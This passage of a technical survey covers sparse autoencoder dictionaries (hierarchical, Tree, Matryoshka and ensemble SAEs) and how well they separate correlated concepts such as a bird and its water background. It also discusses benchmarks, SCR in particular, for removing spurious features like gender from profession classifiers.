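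The evidence for the geometry behind the method is also weaker than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in CLIP, the cosine between a parent and its differences from its children averaged close to zero. But they had defined the parent as the average of its children, so the differences sum to zero, and so do their inner products with the parent. The near-zero average is therefore weak evidence that each difference is perpendicular to the parent.

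HCEP's use of class averages is its main limitation in separating correlated concepts. In the earlier example with bird and background, the two class averages are u + ρv and −(u + ρv), so the vector for their parent, "bird", is zero. The dictionary direction for "waterbird minus bird" is therefore u + ρv, the same mixture of bird and background as the difference of means. HCEP never searches for the background separately, because water is not an ancestor of waterbird in the tree.

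One published example may show this happening. Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction for "polar bear minus bear" with short text descriptions and asked GPT-5 to summarise the ten closest, which it did as "thick matte white fur blending with snow". None of the ten descriptions mentions snow, so GPT-5 may have added it, but one reads "white fur blending with surroundings". The precision and recall scores can't detect such a mixture, because they only compare the concepts HCEP selected with the correct path in the hierarchy. On typical pictures, a small snow component in the polar bear direction would make that path easier to find.

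## Dictionaries built as trees, and a test of their hierarchies

HCEP needs a ready-made hierarchy such as WordNet. Other designs learn the hierarchy together with the dictionary by giving specific latents a parent and letting them fire only when the parent does. This is risky for correlated concepts, because a concept that often occurs with another can look like its parent. For example, water appears with most waterbirds, much as the general punctuation feature fires on every comma.

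### The hierarchical SAE

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, base their design on a finding by Park and colleagues about concepts with several possible values, such as the breeds of dog. In language models, such a concept has two representations. One direction indicates whether the text is about a dog at all. A separate low-dimensional subspace contains one point for each breed, and these points form the corners of a polytope (a triangle, for three breeds). The vector for a corgi is then a sum:

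corgi = dog + (corgi, given dog)

The hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, has the same structure. Its top level is an ordinary SAE that keeps the 32 strongest latents. Each top-level latent has a small SAE of its own, called an expert, which projects the activation into a subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions, keeps one of its 16 or 64 sublatents, and projects the result back. The full reconstruction is

x̂ = sum over active parents j of [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ]

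where zⱼ and dⱼ are the parent's activation and direction, Vⱼ projects into the expert's subspace, and Uⱼ projects back out. An expert runs only if its parent is active, so "corgi" can't fire without "dog".

This also keeps the added computation small. Most of an SAE's computation goes into comparing the activation with every top-level latent. For Gemma 2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, a top level of 16,384 latents takes about 38 million multiplications per input. With 4-dimensional subspaces, the projections for 32 active experts add about 0.6 million, or less than 2%. With 16 sublatents each, the 16,384 experts contain 262,144 sublatents.

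Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B, recorded on Wikipedia articles in many languages. With 64 sublatents per parent, an H-SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE that took four times as much compute to run. In the first-letter test, the H-SAE had less absorption than an ordinary SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

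They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. In the H-SAE, the English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 in an ordinary SAE. The other language pairs improved by similar amounts, so the H-SAE has fewer duplicate latents for the same concept in different languages.

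Examples are the only evidence that the tree is a hierarchy of meanings. A "marriage" latent had sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage, and a "Bay Area" latent had one for Stanford, which is a part of the Bay Area rather than a kind of it. The gate requires only that the parent be active whenever the child is, so a child can represent a kind of the parent concept, a part of it, or something that usually appears near it.

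Keeping one sublatent per parent suits dog breeds, because a purebred dog has only one breed, but it suits a bird and its background less well. If a "bird" latent has sublatents for species, and no active top-level latent represents water, hedging would mix some of the representation of water into the sublatent for gulls.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, instead train a series of SAEs jointly and learn which latents in one are parents of latents in another. An extra loss term strengthens the alignment between parents and children.

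### Pairs that fire together without sharing a meaning

Most SAEs are not built as trees, so researchers look for parent-child pairs of features after training. They accept a pair if the parent is also active on more than a threshold share of the child's activations. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) calls this criterion activation coverage and shows that it accepts unrelated pairs.

In one of their examples, the candidate parent fires on about 20% of all tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Most of the interpretable, more selective latents fire only where it fires, so by this criterion it is the parent of nearly all of them. In another, the candidate responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent for "Monday" is a sensible child, but a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" also passes because the time latent fires weakly on political words.

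A spurious concept can pass more easily than either of these. In the two-concept example, the share of waterbirds that appear on water is (1 + ρ)/2. If the latents detect both concepts perfectly and the threshold is 0.9, water counts as a parent of waterbird once the correlation ρ exceeds 0.8. Water would pass in the Waterbirds training set, where the share is 95%.

### The reconstruction condition

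Cao and colleagues add a requirement about directions. Let d꜀ and dₚ be the dictionary directions of the child and parent, and let d* be the true direction of the child's concept. The reconstruction score of the pair is

S = min(d*·d꜀, d*·dₚ)

The score S is high only if both dictionary directions point partly along the concept's direction, d*. Cao and colleagues estimate d* by training a linear classifier to separate tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. If a comma's activation is p + q, where p is the punctuation direction and q is the comma-specific direction, each has a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, so S is 0.71. For the political latent, the time direction contributes little, so S is low.

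They also keep activation coverage because the reconstruction score alone can pick the wrong parent. For example, a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with the estimated direction for "Monday" than the time latent did. The prefix resembles the start of the word but isn't a more general version of its meaning.

A spurious companion can satisfy both requirements, because a waterbird on water has the activation u + v, the same form as the comma's p + q. Estimating d* from correlated data makes the problem worse. With noise of variance 1 and ρ = 0.9, the least-squares classifier for the bird points along u + 0.76v. Its cosine is 0.80 with the bird direction and 0.60 with the water direction, so the pair scores 0.60, not far below the comma's 0.71. Without noise, water would score 0, but real activations are noisy.

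The two cases differ in whether they have exceptions. A comma is always a punctuation mark, but some waterbirds stand on land. Activation coverage and the reconstruction score both summarise all the data, where such exceptions are rare.

### Training the tree

The Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four levels. Each latent has at most one parent, at an earlier level, and a latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does, which guarantees activation coverage. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so parents have to help reconstruct inputs on which their children fire. At regular intervals, the training procedure moves latents that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated loss per child.

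Cao and colleagues analyse this loss for a single concept. An ordinary loss can leave the parent's direction unrelated to the child's concept. The multi-level loss avoids this, but it may make the parent learn the child's concept. Training can therefore improve the reconstruction score by moving the parent's direction toward the child's, without finding a better parent. For example, if the tree puts a waterbird latent under a water latent, the loss pulls the water direction toward the waterbird direction.

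The main tests used GPT-2 Small and dictionaries with 24,576 latents. The hierarchy test sampled 100 parents from each SAE and accepted a parent-child pair if both directions were among the five most aligned with the estimated d*. The Tree SAE had a much larger share of acceptable pairs than TopK SAEs (ordinary SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active per input), Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAEs. This is good evidence that the training achieves its aim, but weaker evidence of a real hierarchy, because the test measures almost the same properties that the training promotes.

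In the other tests, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption as the Matryoshka SAE, while MP-SAEs had more than TopK SAEs. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, but less accurately than the MP-SAE. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to represent different cases. The rigid tree left many latents permanently inactive, and some of its pairs still violated the reconstruction condition. None of the tests used concepts with a known spurious correlation.

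### Requirements for a hierarchy

Because each of these designs came with its own tests, their hierarchies are hard to compare. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, therefore propose seven general requirements:

- Every latent in the hierarchy represents something a person can recognise.
- A child is more specific than its parent.
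- The children of one parent resemble each other.
- The parent is active whenever one of its children is.
- When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong as the child.
- An active parent usually has at least one active child.
- The parent's activation increases with the activations of its children.

They score each requirement without labels. To measure how specific a latent is, for example, they calculate how similar the images that activate it are to each other, and they expect a child's images to be more similar than its parent's. The score for the fourth requirement, activation implication, is

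s_ai(p, c) = P(parent p is active | child c is active)

This is the same quantity as activation coverage. The score for the last requirement, conditional correlation, is

s_cc(p) = Spearman correlation between aₚ(x) and the largest a꜀(x) among p's children

where a is a latent's activation on image x, and the calculation uses only images on which at least one child is active. The Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the parent is always stronger when its strongest child is stronger, and −1 if it is always weaker.

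### Soft absorption

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studies ordinary, or "hard", absorption, in which a parent latent fails to fire because a child latent has taken over part of its direction. Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form, in which the parent still fires but its activation weakens as the child's grows.

The punctuation example can be extended to show this. Let the activation of a comma be p + tq, where the strength t varies from one comma to another. The correct dictionary has the directions p and q. Now replace q with the direction of 0.5p + q, scaled to length 1, so that the comma latent contains some of the punctuation direction. Both dictionaries reconstruct every comma exactly, with these activations:

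| Strength t | Correct dictionary: punctuation, comma | Soft absorption: punctuation, comma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.00, 1.50 | 0.25, 1.68 |

With soft absorption, the punctuation latent fires on all three commas, so activation implication is a perfect 1, but conditional correlation is −1. Ablating the comma latent would also remove part of the punctuation concept.

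A penalty on the sum of activations favours soft absorption, because it lowers the sum in every row. A limit on the number of active latents does not favour it in this example, since both dictionaries use two. Grandien and colleagues suggest that avoiding both forms of absorption may require rethinking the sparsity constraints in SAE training. They think a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

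A low positive conditional correlation is ambiguous, while a clearly negative one is better evidence of soft absorption. In the correct dictionary, the punctuation latent is always 1, so it has no correlation with the comma latent either. More generally, a perfect dictionary would score about 0 if the strengths of parent and child varied independently. Grandien and colleagues expect a positive correlation because they treat activations as evidence, and strong evidence for a tennis racket is also evidence for tennis. The average score was above zero for every SAE they could evaluate, but each SAE had many parents with negative scores.

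### Scores on images

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents, 64 of them active, on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4, a multimodal language model. Two of the types were Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues' version nests dictionary sizes, and Zaigrajew and colleagues' version nests the number of active latents.

Only the H-SAE comes with its own hierarchy. For the other dictionaries, the researchers inferred one from which latents fired together. For CLIP, they recorded activations on 500,000 images and made latent i a parent of latent j if at least 90% of j's total activation fell on images where i was active. They then removed small isolated groups and any latent with more than about 300 children, which would exclude meaningless parents like the one that fired on 20% of tokens. They calculated the scores on another 500,000 images.

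The table gives the size of each hierarchy for CLIP. It describes the scores in words because Grandien and colleagues report most of them in charts.

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Children more specific than parents? | Activations of parents and children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 (35%) | 80 | Yes, strong score | Children rarely active with parents; strengths inconsistent |
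| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 (16%) | 2 | About random | More consistent than TopK |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 (54%) | 1,147 | Clearly at the top two levels, less so below | Generally better than nested sizes |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | No hierarchy to score | No hierarchy to score |
| H-SAE | 6,137 (100%) | 0 | Almost never | Children often active with parents; strengths poorly correlated |

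The most surprising result is in the first row, where a plain TopK SAE produced a hierarchy covering about a third of its latents without any special training. Children were more specific than their parents and siblings resembled each other, but the hierarchy was weak in how its latents fired. The sixth design, which applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of latents, was no better.

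The MP-SAE had the most accurate reconstructions of all six but almost no pairs of latents that consistently fired together. Grandien and colleagues suggest that subtracting one latent's contribution prevents similar latents from firing afterwards. However, the MP-SAE was designed for children whose directions are perpendicular to their parents', and subtraction would not suppress those. Its nearly empty hierarchy therefore suggests that it learned few such pairs from CLIP.

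Linking the MP-SAE's latents by activation similarity instead did produce a hierarchy, with about 504 latents. Children were more specific than their parents in only 3% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Activation implication was 0.12 and conditional correlation was 0.34.

The H-SAE's failure contrasts with the examples from Muchane and colleagues. Some of its parents represented coherent concepts, such as kitchens and living rooms, but its children often represented nothing recognisable. The difference may come from the setup as much as from the design, because this H-SAE had only 361 parents and trained on a few million images at most, whereas Muchane and colleagues used thousands of parents and a billion text activations. Even so, the result shows that a child gated to fire only with its parent can still lack a sensible meaning.

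The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had the deepest hierarchy, but part of that depth may be redundancy. For about 1,700 of its latents on CLIP, more than half of the images that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both. Grandien and colleagues found that latents in the lower levels often fired together and had increasingly subtle hierarchical relations.

Results were similar for all three image encoders, and changing the 90% threshold did not alter the main comparisons between designs. The evaluation did not include the Tree SAE.

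### Whether the scores can expose a spurious parent

The 90% rule guarantees the high activation implication of the inferred hierarchies, so this result is not an independent finding. The rule also accepts as a parent any concept that accompanies the child often enough. Suppose it makes water the parent of waterbird, boat and swimmer. Pictures of water are more varied than pictures of waterbirds, so the child is more specific than its parent. The children's pictures resemble each other because they all contain water, and a picture of water will often activate at least one child. Water would therefore do well on all of these scores despite being a false parent.

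The two scores that compare strengths might reveal the problem. A large bird covers much of the water behind it, so the water latent could weaken as the bird latent strengthens. But soft absorption has the same effect on true parents, so a poor score could have either cause.

Grandien and colleagues found a spurious parent that responded mainly to birds in flight against an open sky. Its children included latents for the moon, plants and birds. They attribute this group to spurious co-occurrence and present it as a typical failure. They did not count how often such groups occur or test the scores on data with a known spurious correlation.

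They checked the scores for specificity and sibling similarity on ImageNet's class hierarchy. Children were more specific than their parents in 94% of pairs, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86. This shows that a correct hierarchy gets high scores, but not that a hierarchy of concepts that often occur together would get low ones.

A stricter threshold only partly solves this problem. It would exclude water as a parent if 5% of waterbirds appeared on land, but it would also exclude true parents that occasionally fail to fire because of absorption or noise. In the experiments, the hierarchies shrank noticeably at very high thresholds.

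A more direct test would calculate activation implication only on pictures of waterbirds on land, where a latent for birds in general should stay active and a latent for water should not. This would require enough of these pictures, and researchers would already have to suspect that water is the problem.

Spurious parents matter for removal because one proposed use of a hierarchy is to change a concept and all its children together. If waterbird is a child of water, removing the water background this way also removes the bird. In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, this happens automatically because setting the water latent to zero before the gate is applied turns off every latent below it.

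## Removing a spurious concept from a classifier with dictionary features

A dictionary with a sensible hierarchy may still not help remove a spurious concept. The most direct test is to train a classifier on data where a spurious concept predicts the class, ablate the latents for that concept, and measure accuracy on data without the correlation. Researchers have run this test mostly on language models, with a person's gender as the spurious concept and their profession as the class.

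### SHIFT: a person chooses the latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced the test together with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The classifier predicts a profession from a short biography in Bias in Bios, the dataset from which SPLINCE and LEOPARD erased gender. In the training set gender and profession coincide perfectly, for example because every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. SHIFT then has three steps:

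1. Find the SAE latents that affect the classifier's output, and arrange them in a graph (a circuit) that shows how they influence one another.
2. Have a person inspect these latents and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example.
3. Ablate the marked latents.

The test set contains equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so a classifier that relied entirely on gender would match the profession label 50% of the time and the gender label 100% of the time. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that, after SHIFT with an ordinary SAE, the classifier matched the profession label 88.5% of the time and the gender label 54.0% of the time. It had therefore almost stopped using gender, and most of the improvement came from the ablation step. An SAE specialised for rare concepts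 raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7%. It captured information that the ordinary SAE had left in its reconstruction error, which cannot be ablated.

This result is impressive because the correlation in the training set is perfect. In the two-concept example, no estimate from such data can separate bird from background. SHIFT avoids this problem by using information from outside the training set. The SAE learns its dictionary from general text, where some professors are women, and the person knows that a pronoun doesn't determine whether someone is a nurse.

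### Spurious Correlation Removal: a probe chooses the latents

A test that needs a human judge is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, automated it as Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). For one pair of professions, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier for profession on the language model's activations, using only male professors and female nurses.
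2. Train a second linear classifier, the probe, to predict gender.
3. Rank the latents by how much they contribute to the probe's output.
4. Ablate the highest-ranked latents. SAEBench uses 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and presents 20 as its main setting because a person could still check that many by hand.
5. Measure accuracy for profession on a balanced set.

The third step is simple because the probe is linear. Its output on the SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, z·(w·d), where w is the probe's weight vector, z is the latent's activation, and d is the latent's dictionary direction.

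The score compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_biased is the accuracy of the biased classifier before ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Suppose these are 60% and 95%, and ablation raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 74%. The score is 14/35 = 0.4, so ablation recovered 40% of the lost accuracy. If accuracy fell to 53% instead, the score would be −0.2.

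A dictionary scores well only if the ablated latents contain all of the information about gender (completeness) and little else (isolation).

Automating SHIFT loses one of its advantages, because ranking features by the probe requires gender labels. The oracle classifier also requires a balanced set, and anyone with such a set could retrain the last layer on it, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. SCR is therefore useful for comparing dictionaries but not competitive as a way to repair a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks.

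Setting latents to zero can also leave accuracy low even when the SAE separates the concepts well. Suppose profession is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, gender is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the biased classifier adds them with weights 1 and 1.5. Gender then decides every prediction, and accuracy on balanced data is 50%. Suppose the SAE represents gender perfectly, with one latent that is 2 for women and 0 for men, plus a constant offset of −1. Ablating the latent gives everyone a gender of −1, so the classifier treats everyone as a man. Its outputs are −0.5 for nurses and −2.5 for professors, both negative, so it labels everyone a professor and accuracy stays at 50%.

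The score is 0, although the dictionary separated the two concepts exactly. Setting the latent to its average value of 1 would have given 100% accuracy. An SAE with separate latents for men and women would also have given 100%, because ablating both sets everyone's gender to 0.

### Matryoshka SAEs

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR scores on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. Hierarchical designs led the others by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. Bussmann and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had a clear lead on SCR at the same layer, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 20 to 320. The two results are not independent, because Bussmann and colleagues took their six comparison designs from SAEBench.

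Matryoshka SAEs did not lead consistently. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than other designs, and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, they had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work well.

On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs also generally scored higher as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while most other designs scored lower. Ablating 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary, but the pattern persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents. They think feature splitting and absorption are the likely causes.

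If so, the gain may have little to do with separating gender from profession. A dictionary with one general latent for female words needs fewer ablations to remove gender than one with separate latents for "she", "her" and dozens of names. This would improve completeness and raise SCR even if the gender latents contained as much information about professions as before.

### Ensembles that decompose the residual

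*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tests a recursive method called boosting, which trains one SAE on the activations and each later SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, up to eight in total. The MP-SAE also works on residuals, but it uses the same dictionary in every round, while boosting learns a new one each time. The paper compares boosting with bagging, which averages the reconstructions of eight SAEs trained independently from different random starting points, and with a single expanded SAE that has as many latents as all eight together.

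The table gives SCR scores with 20 latents ablated, averaged over five runs. For both models, each SAE in an ensemble had 16,128 latents, so the ensembles and the expanded SAE each had 129,024. The Pythia-160M SAEs kept 128 latents active per input, so an ensemble had up to 1,024 active.

| Model | Professions | Single SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Professor, nurse | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
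| Pythia-160M | Architect, journalist | 0.485 | 0.703 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| Pythia-160M | Surgeon, psychologist | 0.543 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.746 |
| Pythia-160M | Attorney, teacher | 0.318 | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.341 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | 0.406 | 0.154 | 0.415 | 0.594 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | −0.391 | −0.339 | −0.259 | −0.528 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Surgeon, psychologist | 0.206 | 0.291 | 0.121 | 0.415 |
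| Gemma-2-2B | Attorney, teacher | −0.126 | −0.252 | −0.099 | 0.237 |

Boosting had the highest score for three of the four pairs on each model. On a still smaller model, Pythia-70M, it had the highest score for all four, but its scores were only 0.013 to 0.066, so it recovered at most 7% of the lost accuracy.

The differences between pairs are larger than most differences between methods. On Gemma, boosting recovered more than half of the lost accuracy for professors and nurses, but it made the classifier much worse for architects and journalists. Either the ablated latents also contained information about the profession, or setting them to zero shifted the classifier's output, as in the calculation above. The score cannot distinguish these explanations. It can also exaggerate a small change when the biased classifier was already nearly as accurate as the oracle, because the denominator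 is then small.

Gadgil and colleagues obtained far higher SCR scores on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 13 times as many parameters. This result also conflicts with the idea that SCR works poorly on small models. However, the two models had different types of SAEs, so the difference in scores may not be due to the models themselves.

Bagging produces redundant latents because independently trained SAEs learn many of the same features. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that this redundancy explains bagging's low scores on Pythia-70M, where there may have been more than 20 near-copies of the gender feature. But bagging did well on Pythia-160M, so redundancy does not always matter.

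Boosting may help because the later SAEs find gender information that the first one missed. They learned more specific features than the first, such as particular programming terms instead of programming in general. But if the first SAE removed a mixture, as in the two-concept example, the residual also contains a mixture, and the later SAEs cannot undo this.

### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, call the dot product of a latent's encoder weights and its dictionary direction the alignment score. In ordinary SAEs many latents have a score near 1, but a substantial fraction have a score near 0, and the latter tend to be harder to interpret. Aligned training fixes the score at exactly 1 for every latent. It does this by adding the right multiple of the dictionary direction d to a freely trained vector a:

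e = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²)·d

where e is the vector of encoder weights. The dot product of e and d is then a·d + (1 − a·d) = 1.

With about 65,000 latents, aligned training improved SCR on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level tested. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was increasingly better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective, but the Gemma result points the other way, because an SAE with a higher L0 has more active latents and is less selective. Most of their experiments use the original ReLU SAE, which had the lowest SCR of any design in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, so the improvement may be over a weak baseline.

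The constraint does not itself favour separate concepts. In the punctuation example, the absorbed dictionary satisfies it as well as the dictionary with the true directions p and q does. The absorbed dictionary's punctuation latent has encoder weights p − q and direction p, and its comma latent has encoder weights √2·q and direction (p + q)/√2. In both latents, the dot product of the encoder weights and the direction is 1. A merged latent for bird and background also satisfies the constraint, because its encoder weights and direction can both be (u + v)/√2. Aligned training reduces the number of latents that never fire and makes dictionaries more similar across training runs. Any benefit for correlated concepts would have to come indirectly, for example from having more usable latents.

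### How much an SCR score shows

All these comparisons assume that a better dictionary gets a higher score. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, tested this assumption in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR to evaluate SAEs.

The strongest evidence comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations, whose true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on them, each with 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45, and measured how well their directions matched the true ones. He also built a perfect SAE by hand from the 4,096 most common true features. With 10 latents ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one, possibly because the perfect SAE has a single latent for the spurious feature, so ablating 10 also deletes nine others.

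Better dictionaries scored higher or lower depending on the number of ablated latents. The table gives the rank correlation between a trained SAE's SCR score and how closely its directions match the true ones.

| Latents ablated | Correlation with the true match |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

The positive value at 10 is not reliable either. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the design of the artificial data, though he ran each variation with only one random seed.

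Similar problems appeared with real language models. Chanin tracked two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs during training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents ablated, SCR scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With 10 latents ablated, scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. The ranking of the four SAEs also changed between small and large numbers of ablated latents. Karvonen and colleagues had reported similar trends when ablating 5 to 50 latents.

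Random variation adds to the uncertainty. For a public SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the average score over five evaluations was 0.174 with 10 latents ablated and 0.351 with 500. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 95%, these scores would mean that accuracy rose from 60% to about 66% and 72%. A difference between single evaluations of two SAEs would be reliable only if it were at least 0.031 with 10 latents ablated, or 0.086 with 500. Many of the gaps in Gadgil and colleagues' results for Pythia-160M and Gemma are larger than this, but their Pythia-70M gaps between boosting and the expanded SAE are all below 0.02.

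Small changes to a Matryoshka SAE are especially hard to judge by SCR. Chanin trained four variants with different numbers of nested levels, using three random seeds for each. With 5 or 10 latents ablated, the best variant was different for each seed. This weakens Bussmann and colleagues' finding that five levels remove spurious concepts better than three. It may also explain the earlier result that the best weighting of the levels for SCR differed from the best weighting on other measures. The class-ablation test used in those comparisons is not a more reliable alternative, since Chanin advises against it too.

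It is therefore still uncertain whether multi-level dictionaries are better at removing spurious concepts. Matryoshka SAEs have an advantage on Gemma that is large compared with the noise, and they also matched the true features best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. But their advantage on SCR depends on the model and on L0, and a correct dictionary can score below an incorrect one on this test.

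Even if SCR scores were reliable, they would reflect only a few latents out of tens of thousands, because SAEBench bases SCR on two datasets. Gender in biographies may also be easy to separate from profession, since pronouns and first names carry much of the information about gender and other words describe the work. A bird and the water around it in an image are often harder to separate.

A high score also doesn't show that the latents match the language model's features. SCR never runs the language model on the edited activations and measures only how a small classifier, which the researchers trained, responds to the SAE's output. An ablation that repairs this classifier could have a different effect on the text the language model generates.

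### When nobody has labelled the spurious concept

Unlike SCR, SHIFT doesn't need labels for the spurious concept, because a person only has to go through the latents that the classifier uses and judge whether each is relevant to the task. This can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, much as people who used CRAFT learned to predict the errors of a biased husky classifier.

This approach is limited because a person can check 20 latents, but gender probably involves many more. Gadgil and colleagues found that scores on Pythia-70M generally rose as they ablated more gender latents, and the score for Chanin's public SAE doubled when the number ablated went from 10 to 500. Removing only 20 may leave much of the shortcut in place.

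An automatic search could narrow down the candidates by looking for latents that follow the class label, but class-relevant latents follow it too, often less closely than spurious ones. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, 95% of waterbirds and landbirds appear on the matching background. Suppose one latent detects the background perfectly, and another detects the type of bird correctly in 85% of pictures, with errors that do not depend on the background. The background latent then agrees with the class label 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the bird latent. A search that treats the best predictor of the label as the class-relevant latent would keep the background latent and discard the bird latent.

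Looking at the pictures where the two latents disagree doesn't help. The background matches the label and the bird latent is wrong in 14.25% of all pictures, while the reverse is true in 4.25%. So when the latents disagree, the label matches the background 77% of the time.

Training the SAE itself to align its latents with the classes would have the same problem. It might produce cleaner latents for whatever predicts the label, but a background that predicts the label well would get a latent as readily as the bird would.

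Data from outside the training set can show that two concepts are separable. If a bird latent and a water latent fire together in 95% of the training pictures but rarely in a broader collection, the correlation is specific to the training set. But that difference doesn't determine which concept defines the class. Anyone can tell that a feminine pronoun in a biography is not part of a nurse's work, but it may take a dermatologist to decide whether a reddish tint in a photograph of a skin lesion comes from the disease or from the camera.

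## When correlated directions can be recovered at all

A broader collection of pictures can separate bird from water only because it contains pictures of each without the other. If the two always appear together, no decomposition of the activations can find their individual directions, whatever its size or number of steps.

### Why perfect co-occurrence defeats every method

Suppose every picture that shows a bird also shows water, and both have the same strength z. If u is the bird direction and v the water direction, the activation is

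x = z·(u + v)

When two concepts are perfectly correlated, as in the two-concept example at ρ = 1, any pair of directions with the same sum fits the activations equally well. A network that stores u + t and v − t, for any vector t, produces the same activations as one that stores u and v, so a method that uses only activations must give the wrong directions for at least one of the two networks. Using an earlier layer or a single image location helps only if the concepts are not perfectly correlated there.

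Something else has to break the tie:

- **Counterexamples.** A picture of water without a bird has the activation z·v, which rules out every other choice of t.
- **Labels.** These help only alongside counterexamples. If bird and water always occur together, their two columns of labels are identical and add nothing.
- **Interventions.** Replacing the water in one picture with land, and changing nothing else, shows directly how the background changes the activation.
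- **Structural assumptions.** These have to be strong. If u and v must be perpendicular, infinitely many pairs still add up to the same vector. Requiring equal lengths as well leaves a single pair in two dimensions, but infinitely many in three or more.

A method without labels needs both counterexamples and an objective that gives the true directions a better score than a mixture that fits the data equally well.

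### What an optimal dictionary requires

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out which dictionaries can be optimal under the usual SAE objective. Dorrell writes the weight of the sparsity penalty as 2λ and sets every dictionary direction to length 1. He replaces the encoder with the best possible activations for each input, so the results describe an ideal that a trained SAE may not reach.

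The theory concerns small changes that would lower the loss. Suppose the bird latent is active whenever the water latent is. Then slightly lowering the bird latent's activation on pictures with water, and tilting the water direction toward the bird direction to compensate, reduces total activity without changing the reconstruction. A picture of water without a bird blocks this change, because the bird latent is already at zero there and can't go lower.

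For two latents i and j that are sometimes off together, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest activation of j while i is off) / (average activation of j)

where θ is the angle between their directions. The same must hold with i and j exchanged. With many latents, the condition becomes a statement about reweighting. Take only the inputs on which latent i is off. Some weighted average of them must give every other latent j an activation of (1 − cos θ) times its usual average. For perpendicular directions, this means that after removing all the pictures with birds, one can reweight the rest so that water is as common as before.

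Two datasets of 1,000 pictures show what this demands. Bird and water have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they are present.

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and water | 190 | 190 |
| Bird only | 10 | 20 |
| Water only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 790 | 790 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Largest water activation without a bird, divided by average water activation | 1 / 0.20 = 5 | 0 / 0.19 = 0 |
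| Largest bird activation without water, divided by average bird activation | 1 / 0.20 = 5 | 1 / 0.21 = 4.8 |

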